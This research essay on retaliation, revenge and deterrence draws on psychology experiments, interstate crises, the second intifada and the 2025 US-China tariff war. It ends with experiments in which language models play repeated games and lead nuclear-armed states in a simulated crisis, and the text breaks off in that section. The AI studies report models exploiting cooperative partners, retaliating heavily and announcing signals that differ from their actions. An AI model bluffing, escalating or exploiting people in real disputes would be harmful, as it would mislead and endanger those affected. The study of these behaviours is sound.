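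Participants probably understood that the chance of detection was relevant, even though they ignored it. In a separate check with 117 students, 68 per cent matched the chance of detection with deterrence theory. In a later study of 351 people, Carlsmith and colleagues found that participants strongly favoured deterrence in theory but still seemed to set individual sentences entirely by what the offender deserved.

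Preventing the same offender from striking again also seemed to matter little. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) found that people gave longer sentences for more serious offences but not for offenders who were more likely to reoffend. Princeton students are hardly typical of the public, but *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar gap between words and actions in nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

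Participants who sentence a stranger in a story give up nothing and avenge nobody, so these studies are only indirect evidence about retaliation. They do suggest being cautious about inferring vengefulness from severe punishment. The employer who fines thieves ten times what they stole has a reaction coefficient of 10 but may bear them no ill will, while a victim who only wants to get even might have a coefficient of 1. If Taylor's "disproportionately large" means large compared with the harm done, the employer is the more punitive of the two.

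### Revenge as an evolved deterrent

None of this rules out deterrence as the reason the desire for revenge evolved. People's motive for doing something can differ from the function that natural selection favoured. People eat sweet fruit because it tastes good, even if they have never heard of calories, but the taste for sweetness may have spread because it led our ancestors to eat foods that kept them alive.

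McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, apply the same distinction to revenge. If people take revenge because they enjoy it, we still need to explain why they enjoy something so risky. They may often not enjoy it much. The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that revenge generally has a low chance of satisfying the avenger. McCullough and colleagues propose that the desire for revenge evolved because offenders and onlookers learned from retaliation that they would not gain by exploiting the avenger. Frank's briefcase owner benefited from his anger in the same way, but on their account natural selection produced the anger.

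They explain what revenge changes using the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much one person values another's welfare compared with his own. Suppose a man gives his neighbour's welfare half the weight he gives his own. He would take 100 dollars even if this cost the neighbour 190. If the neighbour retaliates by causing him 150 dollars' worth of damage, the man ends up 50 dollars worse off and has a reason to be more careful next time.

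This does not mean that he has come to care about the neighbour. McCullough and colleagues distinguish between the regard people show because someone could find out and respond, and the regard they would show anyway. Revenge is supposed to increase the first kind, so it should protect the avenger only against harms that he can detect and trace to somebody.

If revenge evolved as a deterrent, it should also be selective. An accident isn't evidence that the other person places little value on the victim, so people should mainly avenge deliberate harm, as the men in Zurich did when they distinguished between the trustee and the computer. Because revenge can destroy a useful relationship, McCullough and colleagues also propose a mechanism for forgiveness, which should restrain people when the offender is valuable to them and unlikely to exploit them again.

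Krasnow et al. (2016) found evidence that people punish to protect themselves even when somebody else is the victim. When punishers did not know how an offender would treat them, they inferred it from how he treated others, and this inference predicted whether they punished. When they did know, their punishment depended on how he treated them.

Hidden punishment is harder to fit into the theory. A defender can say that the desire for revenge evolved where offenders usually learned they had been punished, and that it still operates in laboratories where they cannot. But Crockett and colleagues point out that in most evolutionary models, punishment works by leaving uncooperative individuals worse off, so that fewer of them appear in later generations. It doesn't have to change anyone's behaviour, so it works even if offenders don't know they were punished. The men's willingness to punish in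 secret fits these models more directly than it fits deterrence.

Adams (2013), commenting on the article by McCullough and colleagues, objects that emotion often influences revenge more than deliberate decisions do. But the theory doesn't require avengers to calculate, since Frank's briefcase owner deters thieves without doing so.

The theory does not imply that revenge is harmless or that it deters people today. McCullough and colleagues cite research finding that the desire for revenge is a causal factor in 10 to 20 per cent of homicides worldwide. A trait could have spread because its benefits outweighed its costs on average, and still lead to killings that protect nobody. Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, question whether revenge in daily life deters people much. Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), in *Revenge*, argue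 that researchers should study individual acts of revenge within the cultural systems around them.

### What onlookers infer from punishment

Deterrence depends on what people conclude from seeing someone punish. They may conclude that he would be dangerous to cheat, or that he disapproves of cheating and would make a good partner. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models the second inference for punishers who were not the victims.

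In the model, some people gain by cooperating when others trust them, and some gain by exploiting that trust. Trustworthy people tend to lose less by punishing selfish behaviour, for example because the victims they protect may return the favour and their many partners may shield them from retaliation. People punish when the benefit to their reputation outweighs what they lose by punishing.

Suppose half of all people are trustworthy, a trustworthy partner brings a gain of 1, and an exploitative one brings a loss of 2. Choosing a partner at random then brings an average loss of 0.5. If 40 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploitative people punish selfishness, then 80 per cent of punishers are trustworthy, and choosing a punisher brings an average gain of 0.4.

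Now suppose people can also help others at their own expense, and that 80 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploitative people do so. If helping and punishing are independent within each type, only 47 per cent of those who punish but do not help are trustworthy, and choosing one of them as a partner brings an average loss of about 0.6. Punishing is no longer enough to make someone a good choice, because failing to help is stronger evidence that he is exploitative than punishing is that he is trustworthy.

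Jordan and colleagues tested the model online with about 1,200 pairs. One member of each pair had a chance to punish a selfish stranger, help a stranger, or both. The other member saw what happened and decided how much money to send the first, who then decided how much to return after the experimenters tripled it. The table gives differences in percentage points from people who did not punish or did not help.

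| Behaviour seen | Extra money sent to them | Extra money they returned |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing, when helping was impossible | 16 | 8 |
| Punishing, when helping was possible | 4 | −0.3 |
| Helping, when punishing was impossible | 39 | 25 |
| Helping, when punishing was possible | 37 | 22 |

People trusted punishers more when punishment was the only evidence they had, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. When helping was also possible, punishers were not measurably more trustworthy than others, and the share of people who punished fell from 41 to 30 per cent.

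Przepiorka and Liebe (2016), in *Generosity is a sign of trustworthiness—the punishment of selfishness is not*, found a less favourable result for punishers. Their *Replication data* cover 186 students in Zurich. Some students punished a selfish division of money, either as its victims or as third parties, and other students then decided whether to trust them. Punishers were no more trustworthy than non-punishers in either role, and third-party punishers were not trusted more. Students who divided money generously were more trusted and more trustworthy.

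Jordan and colleagues' model could explain the difference if the Zurich students saw generosity as the better evidence and so gave punishment little weight. Sample size may also have mattered, because a study of 186 people could easily miss an effect of 8 percentage points.

The students trusted victims less if they had punished than if they had let the selfish division pass, and neither explanation accounts for this. A victim's retaliation may be weak evidence of concern for others, since it could come from anger or self-defence. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis found that people considered punishment by a victim substantially more biased than identical punishment by an unaffected third party. They suspect that such judgements make people more willing to punish the punisher in return. The view that victims are biased has some basis, since the men in Crockett's experiment spent more on secret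 punishment when they had been cheated themselves.

Even third parties benefit from making their motives clear. Kupfer and Tybur's *Third-party punishers who express emotions are trusted more* tested whether showing anger or disgust could do this in three experiments with 1,711 people, and found that punishers who expressed emotion gained trust. Helping the victim is even safer for a person's reputation. Across 24 studies with 21,296 people, *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* reports that people preferred partners who compensated victims to partners who punished offenders, even when they themselves preferred to punish.

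People who lose others' trust by retaliating can still deter them. A reputation for retaliating has little value in a trust game, because the person deciding whether to send money can be exploited but has no chance to exploit the other player. Jordan and colleagues therefore ran another version with an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The proposer in this game has a reason to offer more to someone who seems ready to retaliate. People offered third-party punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 points more in the trust game.

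That small difference concerns people who had punished on behalf of somebody else. The Zurich students saw victims retaliate for themselves, which should reveal more about how those victims would respond to a low offer, but the students played only the trust game with them. A victim who retaliates could lose partners and still be safer from exploitation. Testing this would require giving onlookers a chance to exploit him.

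## The record of states and armed groups

Governments retaliate in view of other governments that could exploit them later, so their history is relevant to whether a reputation for retaliation protects anyone. That history is hard to interpret because nobody can rerun a crisis with a milder response to see what would have changed. The spiral model and the deterrence model each rely heavily on one famous failure, and historians still argue about both failures.

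### 1914 and the 1930s

Spiral theorists often start with the rivalry between Britain and Germany. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Britain, which relied on its navy to protect its food supply, built more ships and settled its quarrels with France and Russia. Many Germans then concluded that hostile powers were encircling them. On this account, both countries armed for safety, and the resulting fear helped turn a Balkan crisis into a world war.

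Historians disagree about what caused the First World War. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders had been willing to fight for dominance in Europe, which would make 1914 a case of aggression. Others divide the blame among several governments. The Anglo-German naval race had cooled by 1912, when Germany gave its army priority, so it is a doubtful cause of a war that began two years later.

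The diplomacy of July 1914 does not fit the spiral model neatly either. Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) compares what German leaders expected from each opponent. Early in the month, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg thought a war confined to Austria and Serbia was about as likely as one against Russia and France. He thought Britain was less likely to join the fighting, and feared disaster if it did.

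When Russia began military preparations, Bethmann concluded that it would probably fight, but he had already accepted that risk. He turned to making Russia look responsible for the war. A forceful British warning reached Berlin only on the night of 29 July. Bethmann then cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, but Austria was too committed to reverse course quickly. Many historians think an earlier British threat might have prevented the war, so the war, the standard example of a spiral, may also be an example of deterrence that came too late.

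Deterrence theorists prefer to cite the 1930s. Britain and France did not use force when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and at Munich in 1938 they let him take part of Czechoslovakia. He broke up the rest of the country six months later and then attacked Poland. Historians disagree about whether he was following a plan of conquest or, as A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961, taking opportunities that other governments gave him. They also disagree about whether the concessions at Munich gave Britain useful time to rearm.

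According to Jervis, Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but doubted that they would keep fighting once he had defeated Poland. Japan's leaders knew that the United States would respond to Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war followed by a settlement. In both cases the aggressor expected retaliation but misjudged how long it would last.

British leaders argued for years about what would deter Hitler. Some thought a stable economy would impress him most, which meant keeping military spending fairly low, while Churchill wanted much larger forces. Jervis thinks neither side tried hard enough to find out how Hitler saw the matter.

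Concessions can sometimes be the better choice, despite the failure at Munich. Treisman (2004) points out that a government with limited resources may weaken itself so much by fighting its first challenger that a second one attacks. Suppose a country has ten divisions and needs seven to deter any opponent. If it loses four in a war over a minor issue, it can no longer deter anybody, whereas it would still have all ten if it had conceded the issue.

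### Reciprocating, bullying and yielding

Theorists picked these two cases because they ended in catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how firmness or concession usually turns out. Political scientists have therefore coded larger numbers of crises by common rules. In *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, Leng and Wheeler (1979) studied 20 serious disputes of the twentieth century and sorted each state's conduct into four strategies: bullying, appeasing, reciprocating (responding in kind) and trial and error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war.

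In *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, a later study of crises that involved military threats, Leng (1993) found that reciprocating worked better when a state showed its resolve before making any cooperative move, combined threats with inducements, and stated its intentions openly. Tit for tat opens with cooperation, but a crisis usually begins after someone has made a threat, and an opponent may then mistake a friendly opening for weakness.

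Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, examined 58 cases in which one state (the challenger) threatened another, and a third (the defender) threatened to fight on the victim's behalf. He counted deterrence as successful if the challenger did not carry out its threat. Success was more likely when the defender could deny the challenger a quick victory, and when it reciprocated both the challenger's diplomatic and military moves.

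Huth coded whether the defender matched the challenger's military moves (tit for tat) and whether its diplomacy was "firm-but-flexible" rather than bullying or conciliatory. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) reports a version of Huth's equation that also includes nuclear weapons. In that version, a tit-for-tat military response multiplies the odds of success by about 5, and firm-but-flexible diplomacy by about 6. Either would raise an even chance of success to roughly 85 per cent.

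These estimates are very imprecise. The 95 per cent range for tit for tat runs from slightly below 1, which would mean no benefit, to about 25. In the 24 cases after the Second World War, firm-but-flexible diplomacy had a correlation of 0.44 with success, compared with only 0.07 for tit for tat. These later cases therefore support flexible diplomacy better than matching every military move.

Huth also found that deterrence failed more often if the defender had backed down under pressure or been intransigent in a past confrontation with the same opponent. An opponent that lost face last time may be less willing to lose it again. This counts against Brodie's advice to seem vindictive, at least between states that will meet again. However, the estimates for past conduct are even less certain in Fearon's version.

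The larger difficulty is that governments choose their responses to suit the crisis. A defender may respond flexibly because the challenger already seems willing to bargain, and such a crisis might have ended peacefully after almost any response.

Other researchers have changed the cases or the statistical model. Signorino and Tarar (2006) used a model that includes the decisions of both attacker and defender, and many of their findings contradicted Huth's. They found that a change that strengthens deterrence at one level can weaken it at another. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* uses stricter criteria for what counts as a deterrent threat and adds compromise as a third outcome between success and failure. Compromise fits poorly into Huth's coding, because a firm-but-flexible defender may keep the peace by giving the challenger part of what it wanted.

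### When a threat works

Huth and his co-author Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in their 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected that most of the cases should not have been in the sample. They accepted only ten of the cases they reviewed as real tests of deterrence, and at most two of those as successes.

Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what deterrence was, but not on how to tell whether a challenger had meant to attack. This mattered because a defender's threat deterred nothing if the challenger was only posturing. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as troop movements and official statements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted documents or other historical evidence of serious intent.

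Huth and Russett replied that scholars need rules for judging intent that do not depend on how the crisis ended, and that Lebow and Stein had not supplied any. A historian who knows that a state backed down may conclude too readily that it was never serious.

Fearon thinks both sides missed how states get into crises. A challenger that expects a defender to fight usually stays away unless it wants something badly enough to accept a war. A defender with a believable threat therefore faces few challenges, mainly from opponents who are hard to deter. The next table shows an example with invented numbers. Two defenders each have 80 opportunistic and 20 determined potential challengers, and both respond to every challenge with a threat.

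| | Defender that seems weak | Defender that seems strong |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists that challenge it | 80 | 5 |
| Determined states that challenge it | 20 | 10 |
| Challengers that back down after its threat | 80 | 5 |
| Success rate in crises | 80% | 33% |
| Fights | 20 | 10 |

The defender that seems strong has a worse success rate than the other defender and half as many fights. It issues 15 retaliatory threats, compared with the other's 100, although both answer every challenge the same way.

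This selection effect would explain Lebow and Stein's result. They kept only the cases in which both sides were plainly serious, which are the cases in which a threat was most believable and least likely to work. The effect would also explain a dispute in 1903, when Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela. German diplomats had not expected the United States to resist, and Germany agreed to arbitration when Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean. Fearon doubts that the American threat was a very credible sign of willingness to go to war, but it worked because Germany had been looking for an easy gain.

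Fearon finds that deterrence succeeded in 18 of the 20 cases in which a minor power challenged a major one, but in only 16 of the other 38. The minor powers mostly probed distant interests that the major power might not have cared to defend, such as Kuwait in 1961, soon after it became independent of Britain.

After 1945, defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 cases, and defenders without them succeeded in 2 of 9. A nuclear threat could have mattered in at most two of the 12 successes, so Fearon attributes the difference mainly to the issues over which challengers were willing to confront a nuclear power.

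Fearon also tested the theory with ties between the defender and the threatened state that a challenger could see before the crisis. Where deterrence had failed, defenders were more likely to fight for an ally or a neighbour. But defenders' deterrent threats on behalf of allies and neighbours failed more often, as the theory predicts, because only a determined challenger would have threatened those states. Trade ties fit the prediction less well.

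Data on crises leave out threats that prevented a crisis altogether. *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions* (Michaels 2022) explains that researchers cannot instead count every year of peace as a success for deterrence, because states stay out of wars for many other reasons. The best evidence comes from records of private deliberations. American leaders who considered invading Cuba in October 1962 were worried about a Soviet move against West Berlin, which is deterrence, but also about world opinion, casualties and the problem of installing a new government in Havana.

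Restraint after a provocation is just as ambiguous. The Johnson administration considered attacking North Korea after it seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and the Nixon administration considered it after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969. Neither attacked, and Michaels cites their fear of escalation in Korea while American forces were heavily committed in Vietnam. A record of these two incidents alone would make the United States look slow to retaliate, although it was bombing another country at the time.

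### Who retaliated in the second intifada

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following a single conflict day by day, because then they don't have to decide which crises to count. More than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis died in the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation that lasted from September 2000 to January 2005. Each side often described its violence as a response to the other's.

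The economists David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman (2008) tested these claims with daily counts of deaths. Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock describe and repeat their analysis in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*. Jaeger and Paserman used a vector autoregression, a pair of equations that predict each side's deaths today from both sides' deaths over the previous 14 days. They also allowed for the day of the week, political milestones and the length of the barrier that Israel was building.

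Jaeger and Paserman found that Israeli deaths helped to predict later Palestinian deaths. If there were no relationship, a pattern that strong would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. When they tested whether Palestinian deaths predicted later Israeli deaths, the figure was 23 per cent, too high to rule out chance. They concluded that Israel reacted predictably to Palestinian violence, but found no evidence that Palestinians reacted to Israeli violence.

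Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010) reached a different conclusion in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*. They counted Qassam rockets fired from Gaza as part of the Palestinian response, even when they killed nobody. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, their data covered 4,874 Palestinian and 1,062 Israeli deaths as well as rocket attacks from 2000 to 2008. After Israel killed Palestinians, Palestinians became more likely to kill Israelis, although the number they killed did not rise measurably. Haushofer and colleagues inferred that Israeli military action led to escalation and did not simply disable the other side.

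In *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (2011), Golan and Rosenblatt criticised the statistics because the usual tests assume that the errors in the equations follow a bell curve. Daily deaths are usually zero and occasionally very high, so the errors do not follow that curve and the tests can mislead. Golan and Rosenblatt proposed using the square roots of the counts to reduce the problem. In *Reply to Golan et al.* (2011), Haushofer and colleagues maintained that a further analysis confirmed retaliation by both sides. They also denied that their conclusions depended on the series having stable statistical properties over time.

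Asali and colleagues then showed that Jaeger and Paserman's result was fragile even with the original data. Under standard criteria for choosing how many past days to include in the model, eight was a better choice than 14. With eight days, the p-value for a Palestinian response fell from 0.23 to about 0.07, still above the usual 0.05 threshold. Models designed for counts with many zeros also indicated that both sides retaliated, with Israel responding faster and much more heavily.

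One study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict measured the strength of each side's response by a "kill ratio", the number of deaths a side eventually inflicts for each death it suffers if the other side then holds back. In the 14-day model, the ratio was 1.32 for Israel and 0.094 for the Palestinians. One Israeli death leads to 1.32 Palestinian deaths, which lead to 0.12 Israeli deaths, which lead to 0.16 Palestinian deaths. By Richardson's test for arms races, this exchange shrinks quickly. If the estimates are roughly right, retaliation added to the killing on both sides but could not have sustained it alone.

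The ratios depend partly on each side's ability to retaliate, so they do not measure how much each side wanted revenge. Israel had a unified command and could strike within hours. Palestinians faced tight restrictions on movement, Israeli forces stopped many Palestinian attacks, and some bombs exploded early. A group that tries to retaliate ten times and succeeds once can have the same ratio as a group that tries once and succeeds.

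All these studies build on a test called Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve a forecast that already uses the other series' own past. A falling barometer helps predict storms in this way, though it does not cause them. Violence by one side could likewise predict violence by the other because a failed negotiation had angered both. Asali and colleagues argue that the relationships they found are causal. But their equations rest on the assumption that the unexplained shocks to the two sides are independent, and a common shock would violate it.

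A negative result is also hard to interpret. Suppose an Israeli raid provokes two Palestinian attacks but kills or captures people who would have carried out two others. The raid has both provoked and prevented violence, but the number of attacks does not change, so the test shows no response. Since both sides retaliated throughout, the data also cannot show how much violence there would have been if either side had been known never to retaliate.

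Results can also depend on what researchers count as a provocation. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* uses a related method to trace exchanges between governments and the jihadist group ISIS. ISIS responded strongly to verbal attacks by governments, mostly by attacking civilians. Its violence peaked two days after a verbal attack and continued for about another two weeks. A researcher who counted only physical harm as provocation would have classed much of this violence as unprovoked. The civilians who suffered it had not provoked ISIS themselves.

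### The tariffs of April and May 2025

A trade war is easier to follow, because governments publish the size and date of each move. When President Trump announced new tariffs on most countries on 2 April 2025, he had already imposed tariffs totalling 20 per cent on Chinese goods since February, and China had responded with tariffs of 10 or 15 per cent on selected American goods. The table gives the rates each government announced. The American column includes the earlier 20 per cent but no tariffs from before 2025, and the Chinese column leaves out the earlier selective tariffs.

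| Date | Move | American rate on Chinese goods | Chinese rate on American goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | United States adds 34 points | 54% | 0% |
| 4 April | China adds 34 points | 54% | 34% |
| 8 April | United States adds 50 points | 104% | 34% |
| 9 April | China adds 50 points | 104% | 84% |
| 9 April | United States adds 41 points | 145% | 84% |
| 11 April | China adds 41 points | 145% | 125% |
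| 12 May | Both cut 115 points after talks in Geneva | 30% | 10% |

China matched each American increase exactly, so its reaction coefficient was 1 in percentage points. Its tariffs covered much less trade, because in 2024 the United States bought about 440 billion dollars of goods from China and sold it about 140 billion. But on 4 April China also restricted exports of several rare-earth metals that American manufacturers could not easily replace. The tariff rates alone are therefore not enough to determine whether China inflicted more harm than it suffered.

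Trump had warned on 7 April that he would raise tariffs by another 50 percentage points unless China withdrew its response, so the increase of 8 April was counter-punishment. On 11 April China announced that it would ignore further increases, since American goods could no longer sell in China at those tariff rates. In the May truce, each side cancelled 91 percentage points of its tariffs and suspended another 24 for 90 days.

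On the deterrence reading, China's retaliation made the tariffs too damaging for the United States to keep. The American government withdrew 115 percentage points of tariffs, while China gave up only measures it had adopted in response. A government that had accepted the first 34 points without retaliating might have faced more demands.

On the spiral reading, retaliation raised a 34-point tariff to 125 points within nine days and nearly halted much of the trade between the two countries. The two governments stopped raising tariffs when there was little trade left for higher rates to block, and the truce mostly undid damage they had done to each other since 2 April.

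Other countries offer a rough comparison. On 9 April Trump suspended the higher new tariffs on most of them for 90 days, leaving 10 per cent, and said that they had not retaliated. The truce cut the April tariffs on China to the same rate as for countries that had not retaliated, but five weeks later and after a costly disruption. China also still faced the earlier 20 per cent.

This favours the spiral reading only if Trump would have treated a compliant China like other countries. He might have kept China's rate high anyway because he may have seen it as a special rival. He also announced the suspension during a sharp fall in the bond market, which could have pushed him to lower tariffs whatever China did. To separate these explanations, historians would need records of what American officials expected China to do and why they agreed to the truce.

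## Experiments with AI models in repeated games and simulated crises

Researchers can put the same AI model through the same simulated dispute many times, change one fact, and see whether its response changes. Historians cannot do this with real disputes. They cannot, for example, rerun the spring of 2025 to see what would have happened if China had accepted the first tariff. Most of these experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a text description of the game's rules and the moves so far, and replies with its next move.

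### One defection and one extra sentence

In an early experiment, reported in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They called the moves F and J, so that words like "defect" would not influence it, and asked for a one-letter answer. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the order of the options, their labels, or the currency of the payoffs made no difference.

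Two follow-up tests make it less clear that GPT-4 was punishing the other player, although its play resembles grim trigger. In one, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, including the first, when it had nothing to retaliate for. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player facing a constant cooperator for nine rounds earns 45 points by always defecting and 27 by always cooperating. Some of what looked like unforgiving punishment in the original game may therefore have been exploitation of a cooperative partner.

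In the other test, the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes. It started cooperating again in round 3, as tit for tat would have. A true grim-trigger player would have ignored the information. People in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's noisy games also forgave single defections. GPT-4 gave only one-letter answers, without reasons. It may have worked out that the defection was probably an accident, or it may have taken the sentence about mistakes as a hint that it should forgive.

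### How models treat defectors and penitents

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments modelled on Axelrod's, with his payoffs. In the first six, models from OpenAI and Google played against ten programs, including tit for tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and successful players multiplied between phases while unsuccessful ones died out. The models were told the chance that a match would end after each round, and they wrote a short explanation of every move, nearly 32,000 in all.

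In most of the tournaments, the chance that a match would end after each round was 10 per cent (a discount factor of 0.9). In one it was 75 per cent (a discount factor of 0.25), which is too high for even grim trigger to deter a selfish player. In that tournament, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2 per cent of its moves, compared with 85 per cent when matches were likely to last. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves and had died out by the third phase. Because no threat of retaliation could have made cooperation the better choice for a selfish player in the short matches, Gemini's behaviour there is not, on its own, good evidence that it is belligerent.

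In the last tournament, these two models played against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and two programs, one that estimated its opponent's strategy and one that moved at random. The first two columns of figures in the table are Payne and Alloui-Cros's. The last two are estimates, calculated from their data, of how often the model would retaliate against a partner who defected once and then always cooperated, and of how many points per round a partner would earn by always defecting. Both estimates assume that the model's rates would stay the same throughout a very long match.

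| Player | Cooperates after only the partner defected | Cooperates after only it defected | Retaliations for one defection | Constant defector's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 64.7% | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 32.3% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.9% | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Tit for tat, for comparison | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash would deter constant defection, because a partner who always defected would earn much less than the 3 points a round that cooperators get. But a partner who defected once by mistake would face nearly six defections in return. Claude 3 Haiku would rarely respond to a mistake with prolonged retaliation, but a partner could score slightly higher by always defecting against it than by cooperating. Tit for tat punishes constant defection more heavily than any of the three models, yet retaliates only once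 for a single defection. A model that retaliates more is not necessarily better at deterring, because much of Gemini's extra retaliation would fall on partners who had already resumed cooperating.

Each model's rate also depends on its opponents. When GPT-4o mini played the ten programs, it cooperated after only 15.5 per cent of its partners' one-sided defections, about a third of its rate in the last tournament. Gemini's rate was 3.4 per cent, and it was the less forgiving of the two in both settings. The rates take into account only the previous round, so they don't distinguish the first defection after a long peace from the latest of many. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

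### Newer models, and retaliation without restraint

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The models played auctions and other competitive games in similar ways. In cooperation games, however, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5 per cent of the time. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of single prisoner's dilemmas.

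The two models at the extremes faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs such as tit for tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. A player who reciprocates cooperates more when its opponents do, so the difference in opponents could explain part of the gap. It cannot explain much of it, because Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99 per cent of first rounds and GPT-5 Nano in fewer than 3 per cent, before either had seen an opponent's move.

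Affonso also measured how each model responded to its partner's last move:

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
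| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

The last column corresponds to Myerson's measure of what a threat is worth. GPT-5 Nano defected in response to 99 per cent of defections, but it defected against cooperators almost as often, so its partners had no reason to cooperate. Counting only its responses to provocation would make it look like a reliable enforcer. Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, cooperated slightly more with partners who had just defected, which gave them a small reason to defect again.

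The data do not support the sharp distinction Affonso draws between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, described as strict reciprocators, and the Gemini 3 models, described as grudge-holders that resemble grim trigger. The middle column cannot distinguish the two strategies, because tit for tat and grim trigger would both score zero there, and GPT-4.1 scores lower in that column than Gemini 3 Pro. A grudge can be seen only after the partner has gone back to cooperating, and the first column mixes those rounds with rounds in which nobody had ever defected.

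Another likely cause of Gemini's lower scores in the first column is that the Gemini 3 models defected in the last round of ten-round games whatever their partners had done. That alone would reduce an otherwise perfect reciprocator's score to eight-ninths, or 89 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.6 per cent, only about five points lower, so grudges probably had little effect.

Payne and Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models were consistently more cooperative than Google's. Affonso's results suggest that such differences do not last more than a few generations of models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Google's rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Model size also matters, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.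 A company that tested one model's readiness to retaliate would have to repeat the test when it installed that model's successor.

### Cooperation when punishment is no longer possible

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than 54 per cent of the time in each round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth and final round. A player who cooperates to avoid the later consequences of defecting would be expected to behave this way. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10 to 20 per cent.

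Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that fairness and mutual benefit appear in their explanations even at the end. But he accepts that they may not have worked out what the last round implies.

Some evidence for this second possibility comes from other models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's public goods game to Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models. People's contributions fall over the rounds when there is no punishment, but those of the Qwen models stayed level or rose, whatever the model's size. The models seemed to take the future into account, since they contributed more when the game had no fixed end. Yet they did not contribute less in the last round, even when Teo told them it was the last.

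His explanation is that the models recognise the type of game and apply the level of cooperation associated with it, without working out what each round calls for. If he is right, a model could also retaliate because retaliation usually follows defection in texts about such games. It would then be acting out of habit, as tit for tat does, rather than trying to deter or take revenge.

In a plain prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the last round cannot show a wish for revenge, because it is also the most profitable move. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round against faithful partners as well as unfaithful ones, so its defections look like exploitation. To detect a wish for revenge, an experimenter would have to make retaliation reduce the model's own payoff and bring no later benefit, as Crockett and colleagues did with people.

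### A simulated nuclear crisis

The players in these games can do little more to each other than withhold or take a few points. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

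On each turn, a model first assessed the crisis and its opponent, and then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which was what it announced, and an action, which was what it did. The two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and each learned the other's signal and action only afterwards. The models picked their actions from 30 verbal descriptions. Payne assigned each description a number that the models did not see. These are some of them:

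| Level | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession |
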